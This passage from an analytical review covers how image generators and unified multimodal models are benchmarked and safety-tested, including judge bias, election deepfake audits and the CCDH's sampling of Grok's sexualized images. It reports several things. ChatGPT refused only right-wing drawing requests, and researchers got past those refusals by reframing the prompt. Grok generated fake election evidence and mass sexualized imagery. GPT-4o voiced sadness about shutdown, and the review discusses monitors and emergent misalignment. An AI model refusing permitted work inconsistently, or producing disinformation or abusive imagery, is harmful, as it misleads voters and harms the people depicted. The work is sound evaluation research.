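A made-up example shows how this could affect a ranking. Models A and B each attempt 100 tasks. The judge can't grade 10 of A's images and passes 18 of the other 90, so A scores 20%. It can't grade 40 of B's images and passes 9 of the other 60, so B scores 15%. If all the ungraded images were wrong, the true results would be 18% for A and 9% for B, and the published scores would understate A's lead. If half of them were correct, the true results would be 23% for A and 29% for B, and the published ranking would be wrong.

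When grading fails because of unreadable writing or objects that don't match the expected ones, the image is usually at fault. But small or overlapping objects make an image hard to grade without making it wrong, and ungraded images should already have passed the easy questions. Still, since most graded images fail, the ungraded ones probably fail at least as often. If so, excluding them makes weak models look better and the gaps between models look smaller. Excluding them is unlikely to change the order of models as far apart as Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 dev, but it could easily change the order of Seedream 5.0 Pro and GPT-Image-2.5, which are 0.2 points apart.

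An evaluator could settle the matter by having people grade a sample of the ungraded images. Without human graders, the evaluator could still compare two models on only the tasks where the judge could grade both, although this excludes the most crowded scenes.

### What rewriting the prompt changes

Rewriting the prompts raised the scores people gave all six models in the GenEval audit, by 2.4 points for Qwen-Image and 22.2 for FLUX.1-dev. The judges always compared the image with the original prompt. FLUX.1-dev was 20 points behind Gemini without rewriting, but the gap was 1.4 points with it. Much of the apparent difference between image models can therefore come from how much detail they need in the prompt. Rewriting also changed GenEval's error, which grew from 10.1 to 15.7 points for FLUX.1-dev but shrank from 17.7 to 14.6 for Gemini.

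The gains on GenEval 2 were just as uneven. The share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev got fully correct rose from 15.3% to 29.5%, while Gemini's rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%. Mun and colleagues' system makes new attempts from several rewrites, and removing the rewrites lowered the score from 71.5% to 59.7%.

On GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2.5's score depended heavily on which model rewrote the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, while PromptEnhancer, a model built for rewriting prompts, raised it only to 15.1. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on tasks that require a hidden calculation rose from 6.5 to 55.8 and the score for written text doubled, but the score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5.

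This pattern suggests that the rewriter solves the problem before the image model starts, for example by listing 23 dice faces that add up to 131. The higher score is a fair measure of the combined system, which is what most users of a commercial product get. It is weak evidence about whether the image model itself has improved, so a comparison of image models should use the same rewriter for all of them or none.

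### Common biases of VLM judges

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, tried several ways of having a VLM judge how attractive a picture is, and each had its own fault:

- When the VLM deducted points according to written rules, most scores bunched at 7 or 8 out of 10.
- When it had to choose the better of two images, it missed small deformities and sometimes invented faults to justify a choice.
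- When it described the image freely before scoring it, it became too critical and counted flaws that weren't there.
- When it answered multiple-choice questions, its results were stable but lost detail.

Comparing each picture with a single reference image made the judgements easier to explain, but the VLM's answer could depend on which side the picture was on. The team settled on comparing pictures with reference images chosen to represent different levels of quality.

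They report two separate scores for faithfulness. One is based on a checklist of 2 to 20 yes-or-no questions per prompt, and the other comes from a VLM trained on experts' reviews, which assesses the whole image and gives reasons for the points it deducts. Each method can catch errors that the other misses, so developers can inspect the images on which the scores disagree.

### Why agreement between judges is not validity

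Benchmarks published in 2026 differ widely in how they check their judges. *GRADE* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on image-editing tasks from ten academic subjects, such as correcting a chemical structure. Its checks concentrated on the questions the judge answers about each edit. GPT-5 wrote the questions, two experts examined each one, and a third cross-checked the results. This is good evidence that the questions cover what the edit requires. It doesn't show that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answers them correctly, but the paper also reports strong agreement between the judge and people.

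*Thinking in Pictures* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human raters. In its benchmark, RIG-Bench, a model has to work out a rule from example images and draw the next one. Twelve people rated outputs for 500 items without knowing which model had made them. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash, might have favoured the two Gemini models among the nine tested, but it ranked all nine in the same order as people did. A second judge, Qwen3.5, ordered three of the 36 pairs of models differently.

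*SciDraw-Bench*, a test of scientific figures that Chen (2026) introduced in *Can AI Draw Science?*, had no human ratings when its first results came out. The table compares the three benchmarks that report agreement between judges:

| Benchmark | Human check | Main judge and people | Between automatic judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenOlympiad | 365 questions | 95.3% agreement | 96.7–97.6% agreement |
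| RIG-Bench | 500 items | correlation 0.77 | correlation 0.82 |
| SciDraw-Bench | not yet done | – | correlation 0.58–0.63 |

In both benchmarks with human ratings, the automatic judges agree with one another more than the main judge agrees with people. If all three of GenOlympiad's judges were wrong on 4.7% of questions, as Gemini was, and their mistakes were unrelated, any two would agree about 91% of the time. They agree 97% of the time, so at that error rate any two would share about two thirds of their mistakes. VLMs learn from similar data, and GenOlympiad's judges also share the questions and scoring code, so a badly worded question misleads them all.

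Replacing one VLM with another is still a useful test because a large disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, though close agreement doesn't show that either is right. Averaging several answers from the same judge, as RIG-Bench does, also doesn't correct its consistent mistakes.

In the SciDraw-Bench pilot, SciDraw AI, a commercial drawing platform, scored 0.91 out of 1, and two general image models scored 0.64 and 0.57. The pilot covered eight tasks, with two images per task from each system. Both judges might reward a tidy, diagram-like layout and miss a reversed arrow that a biologist would notice at once, and they would then agree with each other despite the error. Chen accepts that the scores are not calibrated measurements until experts have rated the figures.

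## Models that both write and draw, from 2025

When one model produces both text and pictures, an evaluator can compare the two. In earlier versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote a prompt and DALL·E 3 drew the picture. In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o itself. The model could then use the text and pictures already in a conversation, for example to keep a video-game character looking the same through several rounds of changes.

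Researchers call models that produce both text and images "unified multimodal models". Some generate an image piece by piece, much as they generate words. In others, a language model passes its internal representation of the request to a diffusion model, which generates the image.

### Drawing what the prompt only hints at

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, tested whether generators can use knowledge that the prompt doesn't spell out. Their 1,000 prompts cover culture, time and space, and natural science. "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" calls for a violin, and a candle in space shouldn't burn as it would on Earth. GPT-4o rates each image from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, and the score combines the three:

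WiScore = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × beauty) / 2

A flawless photograph of a piano would score 0.3 on the Einstein prompt, so a model that averages about 0.3 may be getting very little right.

Niu and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to be direct. "The plant often gifted on Mother's Day" became "Carnation".

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
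| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| BAGEL | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.35 | 0.71 |

BAGEL, a unified model, scored 0.70 on the original prompts when it reasoned in writing before drawing. That is almost as high as its score when the prompt stated the answer, so it probably had much of the knowledge but failed to use it when drawing directly. GPT-Image-2.5 fits the same pattern, since prompt rewriting greatly improved its results on GenOlympiad's hidden calculations. In a later test of newer models, DeepGen 1.0 had the best score on the original prompts, 0.73.

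WISE doesn't test the models on the same questions in text, so it can't show which answers each one could have stated. Some rewrites also add visual details to the answer, such as the one for silver nitrate, which describes a clear, colourless liquid in a transparent container, with no cloudiness. Even so, 60% of the difficult prompts, and 85% of those in physics, stayed difficult after rewriting. Models asked for galvanized steel in the early stages of corrosion often draw red rust instead of the white deposits that form on zinc, which suggests that they also have trouble turning a known fact into the right visual details.

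Changing the judge hardly affects how models rank on WISE, but it does change their scores. Qwen-Image scored 0.62 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.50 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so WISE scores from different judges aren't comparable.

### Recognizing a thing and drawing it

*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recognize and draw the same 300 animals, plants and places. The model answers questions about real photographs, and it draws each subject from a description that identifies it without naming it. Software then measures how similar each drawing is to reference photographs, using features from the vision network DINOv3.

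| Model | Recognition accuracy | Similarity of drawings to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.4% | 0.211 |
| BLIP3o-NEXT | 97.4% | 0.263 |
| BAGEL | 93.7% | 0.295 |
| BAGEL, reasoning in writing first | 96.8% | 0.341 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | – | 0.593 |
| GPT-Image-1 | – | 0.689 |

The two columns use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. A correct drawing of a heron in an unusual pose might have a similarity well below 1. Comparing real photographs of the same subject would show what score a perfect generator could get.

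A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring drawings with both kinds of prompt. Every model did worse with a prompt that described the subject than with one that named it. Qwen-Image, for instance, could draw New York's *Charging Bull* from its name but not from a description of its sculptor and history.

One case comes closer to showing a model that can state something but not draw it. Given an indirect description of a famous phrase, BAGEL correctly identified "I Have a Dream" in its written reasoning and expanded it into an explicit prompt, but the picture didn't contain the words. When Li and colleagues gave BAGEL that prompt as a new request, the words appeared, so the failure occurred somewhere between the reasoning and the drawing.

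Written reasoning helped more with arithmetic. In one problem, the model must draw ducks and dogs that total four animals and ten legs, which means three ducks and one dog. Reasoning in writing before drawing raised BAGEL's accuracy on such problems from about 6% to 25%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, reached only 36%. Li and colleagues suspect that in many designs the connection between the language model and the image generator is too limited to convey the language model's conclusions, and that training data rarely shows how reasoning leads to a picture. They didn't test either explanation by changing a model's design or data.

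Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared the two abilities one fact at a time. Software turned 2,000 photographs into lists of objects, attributes and relations. Each model answered questions about the facts in a photograph and drew a new picture from a description of the same scene. A language model scored the answer and the drawing from 0 to 1 for each fact:

agreement = average of ( 1 − | drawing score − answer score | )

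This formula also raises a model's score when the model is wrong both times. MMaDA had the third-highest agreement, 0.63, but only 0.14 when weighted by accuracy.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had the highest agreement between drawing and answering, at 0.71. Its average scores were 0.795 for drawing and 0.740 for answering. If every score were 0 or 1 and the two abilities were unrelated, agreement would still be 0.64. Whether the model recognizes a fact is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will draw that fact correctly.

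### Sad comics about being shut down

Expressed values are harder to compare than knowledge because there is no reference answer. In April 2025, Daniel Tan and a co-author who writes as eggsyntax published *Show, not tell* on the forum LessWrong. They asked GPT-4o about being shut down and collected 12 answers each as text, comics and images of text. Sadness appeared in 2 of the text answers, 11 of the comics and 9 of the images of text.

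If the form of the answer made no difference, a gap as large as that between 2 and 9 would occur about once in 80 experiments. The gap between 11 and 9 could easily be due to chance. A sad comic is weak evidence about any inner state, since a model trained on human stories could produce one without feeling anything. The result still matters in practice, because a tester who read only the text answers would have missed how the same system responds in pictures.

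Tan and eggsyntax suggest three explanations. OpenAI may have done less safety training on images than on text, GPT-4o may treat the request as role-play, or its training images may present such subjects differently from its training text. A commenter's test suggested that the comic or note format produces part of the effect. This is plausible because a comic needs a story, and a character facing shutdown suggests a sad one. Attempts to reproduce some of the viral examples also failed. People tend to share the most dramatic pictures they get, so viral images are a poor guide to what a model usually draws.

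A controlled version would need to vary format and medium separately. GPT-4o would write a plain answer, a comic script and a personal note as text, then produce the same three as images, with the plain answer shown as a typed page. Suppose sadness appeared in 17% of plain text answers, 60% of written comic scripts and 92% of drawn comics. The comic format would then account for 43 points of the difference and drawing for the other 32.

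The test would also need comics on control topics, such as an office closing or an old car being scrapped. If those comics were just as sad, the result would have little to do with how the model presents itself. Raters should see only transcribed words so that they can't tell which answers came from pictures, though they would then miss visual cues such as a tearful face. With 100 answers per condition instead of 12, the margin of error on a difference would be at most about 14 percentage points.

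Some factual questions would help too, because models can be inconsistent about much less sensitive matters. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave models identical information as text, as an image or as a mixture, and the answers differed even when the models had read the text in the image correctly. The experiment varied the input, not the output, but it shows that a difference between media needn't involve values.

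### Values in a single scene

A picture usually has to show one view of success, while a written answer can list several. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026) generated 28,000 images with four models from prompts such as "a successful person". Of the pictures of success, 62.8% showed a man in a suit at an office desk. They also calculated an effective number of situations for each value, which is low when a few scenes dominate. It averaged 3.5 for the models and 15.2 for people in several countries who had listed situations in which the values mattered to them.

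A model that wrote about family and community but always drew the office would look inconsistent, but it might just be picking its most typical example when it draws. A fair comparison would ask the model many times for a written description of one concrete scene, then compare the distribution of those scenes with that of its pictures. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) offers a way to score the pictures. Several models propose visible evidence of a value, based on either the scenario in advance or the finished image. Several models then judge whether the evidence supports that value, and the majority vote decides.

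### Political skew and refusals in ChatGPT

*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT's text and images on 19 political themes from a Pew Research Center survey. For each theme, GPT-4 wrote 20 short essays from each of three perspectives (general, left-wing and right-wing). A language model was then used to measure which side's essays were closer to the general ones. The left-wing essays were closer on 13 themes and the right-wing essays on four, with two ties.

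For images, ChatGPT used DALL·E 3 to make one picture for each perspective (general, left-wing and right-wing), and GPT-4V rated how similar the pictures' messages were. On average, the left-wing picture was rated 24 percentage points more similar to the general one than the right-wing picture was, but the direction depended on the theme. On the size of government, the general picture was rated 75% similar to the left-wing one and 30% similar to the right-wing one, while on US military supremacy the ratings were 20% and 85%.

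This is weaker evidence about images than about text, because results from a single picture per perspective depend heavily on chance. The measure can also mistake a caricature of one side for a skewed general view. ChatGPT's right-wing picture of government was a sombre black-and-white scene of an oppressive state, which many conservatives wouldn't recognize as their view, and even a neutral picture would differ from it. The similarity between the text and image results isn't surprising, since GPT-4 wrote both the essays and the prompts for DALL·E 3.

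ChatGPT also refused to draw racial equality, racial disparities and transgender acceptance from a right-wing perspective, but refused no themes from a left-wing one. It cited the risk of spreading stereotypes, misinformation or bias, but complied when Motoki and colleagues asked for a "moderate right-wing perspective" or for a story about a researcher requesting such a picture. They found nothing offensive in the results and argue that the refusals were unjustified. The story prompts may have led to milder pictures than the original requests would have, so the results don't establish what ChatGPT was refusing to draw. ChatGPT was still clearly inconsistent in refusing only right-wing requests, and an audit that counted only finished images would miss this, as it would miss the refusals in the Gemini episode.

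### Safer in text than in images

By 2026, researchers were testing safety behaviour across media on a larger scale. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, used 6,802 scenarios designed to draw out harmful text or images, and three VLMs judged the results. The table gives the rate of harmful outputs for written requests:

| Model | Text output | Image output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 26.4% |
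| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4% | 44.0% |
| Show-o | 15.5% | 60.6% |
| BAGEL | 54.5% | 66.8% |
| Nexus-GEN | 43.1% | 42.6% |

Most models were safer in text than in images, but the comparison isn't fully controlled. Lee and colleagues built the text and image scenarios from separate sets of harmful subjects, so some of the gap may come from the subjects. The "Gemini 2.5" results also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images. A stricter test would use requests for the same harmful content in both forms, such as instructions written as a paragraph and drawn as a labelled diagram.

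The refusals suggest one reason for the gap. Most text refusals came from GPT-5 itself, but every image refusal came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned an error. Lee and colleagues think this may reflect extra filters around image generation. If so, the two media have different protections, and a filter for violence or nudity would probably not block a sad comic.

Safety training may also make models more sensitive to harmful words than to harmful pictures in the input. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) introduced a test called *Uni-SafeBench*, on which the open model JanusFlow had a safety score (higher is safer) of 0.505 when both the question and the image were harmful, but only 0.193 when the image alone was.

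### Whether bad training spreads to pictures

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven, and that the model's internal activations before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would be affected. There is little published research on whether the effect extends to the images a model generates.

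Researchers could directly test whether training on harmful text changes a model's pictures by using an open unified model. They could fine-tune it on harmful text alone, then compare the pictures it draws for harmless prompts before and after, using the same seeds. As a control, they would need a second copy fine-tuned on harmless text of the same length and style, because any further training can change what a model draws. If the model has a separate image generator that stays frozen during training, bad behaviour can reach the picture only through what the language model passes to the generator.

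## Harmful output in released systems, 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new image generator showed a harmful picture for about 1% of prompts written to produce one. Eight months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) had estimated that 65% of the images Grok posted on X over 11 days were sexualized. The two percentages can't be compared, because OpenAI's is a share of deliberately difficult test prompts, while the other is a share of pictures users made and published. Outside testers often use a third method, running the same prompts on several companies' products.

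### How OpenAI tests an image system

A system card is a developer's report on a system's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and the filters around them. A language model checks each request and can refuse it before image generation starts. A separate monitor then checks the generator's text and image inputs and its output image.

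OpenAI counts an image as a violation if it breaks the company's own policies. To test the whole system, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce such images in every category it tracks, including sexual content, hate and violence. Software then sorted the results into three outcomes:

| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
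| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Neither new model's rate of unsafe images is significantly lower than that of Images 2.0. OpenAI's statistical test uses only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes, and there were few of these. For example, the percentages for sexual prompts fit a set of 193 prompts in which Images 2.0 showed four unsafe images and Sunburst showed one. Even if Sunburst fixed three failures and added none, all three differences would favor the same system a quarter of the time by chance. Sunburst showed no unsafe images for extremism, but those percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 7%.

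A low overall rate can also hide weak filters. On prompts about wrongdoing, Sunburst's system showed an unsafe image in 2.86% of attempts and blocked 10.2%. Even if every blocked attempt would have produced an unsafe image, about 22% of the unsafe images got through (2.86 out of 13.06). The same calculation for sexual prompts gives 0.6%. The rate for wrongdoing looks low mainly because the generator produced safe images for most of these prompts. OpenAI also warns that the automatic labels may contain errors. If the labelling software and the monitor miss the same kinds of harm, the published rates are too low.

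Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, needs a separate test. For the image generator in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) had outside experts try to get past the safeguards, then turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. The test measured both output that broke OpenAI's policies and refusals of requests that the system should have fulfilled. The Images 2.5 card gives no figure for over-refusal. All the prompts in its main test are meant to break the rules, so a system that refused everything would produce no unsafe images.

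The other two columns show that Sunburst blocked fewer prompts than Images 2.0 and produced more safe images, so its lower rate did not come from blocking more. They don't show how often Sunburst refuses harmless requests, such as a nurse asking for a diagram of a wound. Measuring that would require harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### How one threshold trades two errors

Suppose a monitor gives each picture a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks any picture that scores above a threshold. Of 10,000 requests, 100 would produce harmful pictures and 9,900 harmless ones. Three thresholds might give these results:

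| Threshold | Harmful images shown | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 495 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 20 more harmful images and blocks 89 more harmless ones, or between four and five for each harmful image stopped. Lowering it to 0.5 stops only eight more and blocks another 396, or about 50 for each. Blocking fifty holiday photos may be justified to stop one sexual image of a child, but not to stop one slightly bloody film poster, so developers have good reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of harm. Reducing both the number of harmful images missed and the number of harmless ones blocked requires a better monitor.

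The trade-off also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only one request in 10,000 would produce a harmful picture, the step from 0.7 to 0.5 blocks about 5,000 harmless images for each additional harmful one. A test containing only harmful requests can't measure this. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with separate evaluations on stored data and in live use.

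A count of refusals is also hard to interpret on its own. Greene et al. (2025) cite OpenAI's report that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. That count doesn't show how many similar requests succeeded or how many of the rejected ones were harmless.

### The Brennan Center's election test

Outside testers can use their own definition of harm. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, studied chatbots and image generators between February and August 2026, before the US midterm elections. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, described the method to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team chose false claims that recur across elections, such as rigged voting machines and stuffed ballot boxes, then asked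 chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence for them. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts.

According to Norden, every tool the team tested produced a fair number of deceptive items, many of them very convincing. The chatbots in the study were much more resistant in text, where they disputed every conspiracy theory they were given.

In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reported on a rerun of the spring tests with six image generators. Only one company had made real safety improvements. The table combines the details in Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, with those in EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026):

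| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made one, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Changed little |

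These results do not fully support the title of Ahmed and Doyle's article. Only Meta AI's change is clearly about willingness, since Gemini's concerns realism and labelling. Even Meta AI's change could be due to chance if the testers tried the prompt only once or twice. With one try in each month, a generator that refuses a prompt half the time would have a one in four chance of refusing it in April and accepting it in October.

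Ahmed gives examples instead of failure rates, which makes the size of the changes hard to judge. An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) is more useful here because it measured failure rates. It found that Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65% of test runs. The rate across all four tools tested was 41%, according to CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*. A run counted as a failure only if two researchers agreed, so a later team could repeat the test and compare the rates.

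Partial refusals make scoring harder. When the Brennan team asked Runway, a video and image tool, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. An evaluator testing only Runway could score this as safe, but Ahmed found that the substitution was easy to reverse.

Results can also differ within a single product. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT would only produce a fake government memo marked as fictional, while a faster version agreed to remove the mark. By October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused. OpenAI tested both the standard and the reasoning mode for the earlier *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card, which was sensible because a result from one mode may not apply to the other.

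ChatGPT improved on election fraud, but that did not make it safe on elections in general. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5, by contrast, Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 0.35% of political prompts. Different prompts and different definitions may each explain part of this gap. OpenAI counts images that break its policy, while NewsGuard counts images that spread a false claim, and an image can do one without the other. Grok's reply during the Brennan study was that its list of disallowed activities didn't include election disinformation.

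Whether a fake misleads people also depends on whether they can identify it. The Brennan team asked chatbots whether its fakes were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to attach data about an image's origin. Norden said that in tests after that date, only Gemini read this data and improved.

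None of these tests measures how many voters saw such images or believed them. They are also hard for outsiders to run on a large scale. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* explains that audits cost money and that many generators have no interface for automated testing.

### Sampling Grok's images on X

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, examined images that users had generated instead of writing its own prompts. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit any picture on the site with one click. Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply on 29 December. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million it says the feature produced from 29 December to the end of 8 January.

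An AI tool classified 12,995 of the images as sexualized. For images of children, researchers used an AI-assisted search and then checked by hand whether the person was clearly under 18. They found 101. The estimates for all of Grok's images follow from simple scaling:

estimate = total images × (count in sample / 20,000)

CCDH's published estimates imply a total of about 4.62 million, so each sampled image represents about 231. The margin of error on a share p in a sample of n images, at 95% confidence, is:

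1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

For sexualized images, p is 0.650 and the margin is 0.0066. For sexualized images of children, p is 0.00505 and the margin is 0.00098. Multiplying the limits by 4.62 million gives these intervals:

| Images | Count in sample | CCDH's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualized, likely children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000–28,000 |

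These intervals cover only the luck of the draw, and labelling errors matter more for the larger estimate. CCDH gives its AI tool an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualized, with recall, the share of sexualized images that the tool flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the tool missed nothing, an F1 of 95% means its precision was 90.5%, and the true total for the 11 days would be about 2.7 million. If it raised no false alarms, its recall was 90.5%, and the true total would be about 3.3 million. Labelling errors could therefore shift the estimate by 300,000 in either direction, about ten times the sampling error.

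The estimate for children has different weaknesses. Manual checks should have removed most false alarms, but reviewers can misjudge age from a picture and could not recover images the search had missed. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which may have excluded some of the worst images. The true number could therefore be above the interval.

CCDH's definition of "sexualized" covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It is broad enough to include an ordinary picture of an adult on a beach, as well as many of the images that caused the outcry, such as one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini with white fluid on her head.

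CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many people had consented, how many source pictures were already sexualized, or how many images were edits. Later accounts omitted this caveat. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, calls all 3 million images non-consensual, though CCDH did not measure consent.

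The sample includes only images that Grok posted on X during those 11 days, so the findings don't extend to images that users kept private. If X had removed some images before CCDH collected its data, the sample would underrepresent them. The study counted images, so it doesn't measure how many users made them or how many people appeared in them. A few thousand very active users could account for much of the total.

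A separate analysis by The New York Times (2026) supports CCDH's estimate that there were millions of sexualized images. The newspaper used two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model found images of women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and people reviewed a selection. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate as at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with CCDH's 273,000 a day for men, women and children together. The figures needn't match because the two analyses used different samples and definitions.

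### What X changed

On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image generation on the site to paying users. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer had already called the use of Grok for such images "disgusting". In February, the New York Times article appeared among the documents for a US House Judiciary Committee hearing.

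Some existing images stayed online after the restrictions on new ones. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X. Some images remained available at their own web addresses even after X removed the posts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

A second random sample could show whether the restrictions worked. If they cut the share of sexualized images of children by 90%, another 20,000 images would contain about ten instead of 101, a difference far too large to be chance. The researchers would also need the new total number of images, because the number of sexualized images of children could rise even as their share fell. And if users had moved from public posts to private tools, the sample would show an improvement even if they were making as many of these images as before.

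### Why tests before release can't predict the rate in use

A new feature can raise the rate of harm by changing what people ask for. Suppose one request in 1,000 seeks a sexualized picture of a real person, and one in ten of these succeeds. Then 0.01% of all requests produce such a picture. If a new one-click feature raises the share of such requests to one in five, the rate becomes 2%, 200 times as high, even though the model and its filters have not changed. The surge on X followed a change of this kind. Grok's editing feature let people alter a stranger's photograph where they found it and publish the result in the same place. A test of the image model alone would include neither step.

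OpenAI states that its test results apply to a fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards it evaluated, and that they don't represent ordinary traffic. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary requests resemble the test prompts, which greatly affects the number of harmful images at OpenAI's scale. In November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At Sunburst's failure rate of 1.09%, there would be about 44,000 harmful images a week if one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, but only about 440 if one in 100,000 did.

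Real users also retry. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be lower, because some prompts may never work and a company can suspend the account, or higher, because people learn from refusals and share what they learn. Researchers still found ways past the filters in 2026, as TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* reports.

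A developer can measure the rate of harmful output in use by sampling its own traffic. Rare harms would require very large random samples, so it is more efficient to sample heavily from images that the monitor scores as risky and lightly from the rest, then weight the results to represent all the images. Outsiders can't sample images that stay in private conversations, but CCDH could study Grok because Grok posted its images in public.
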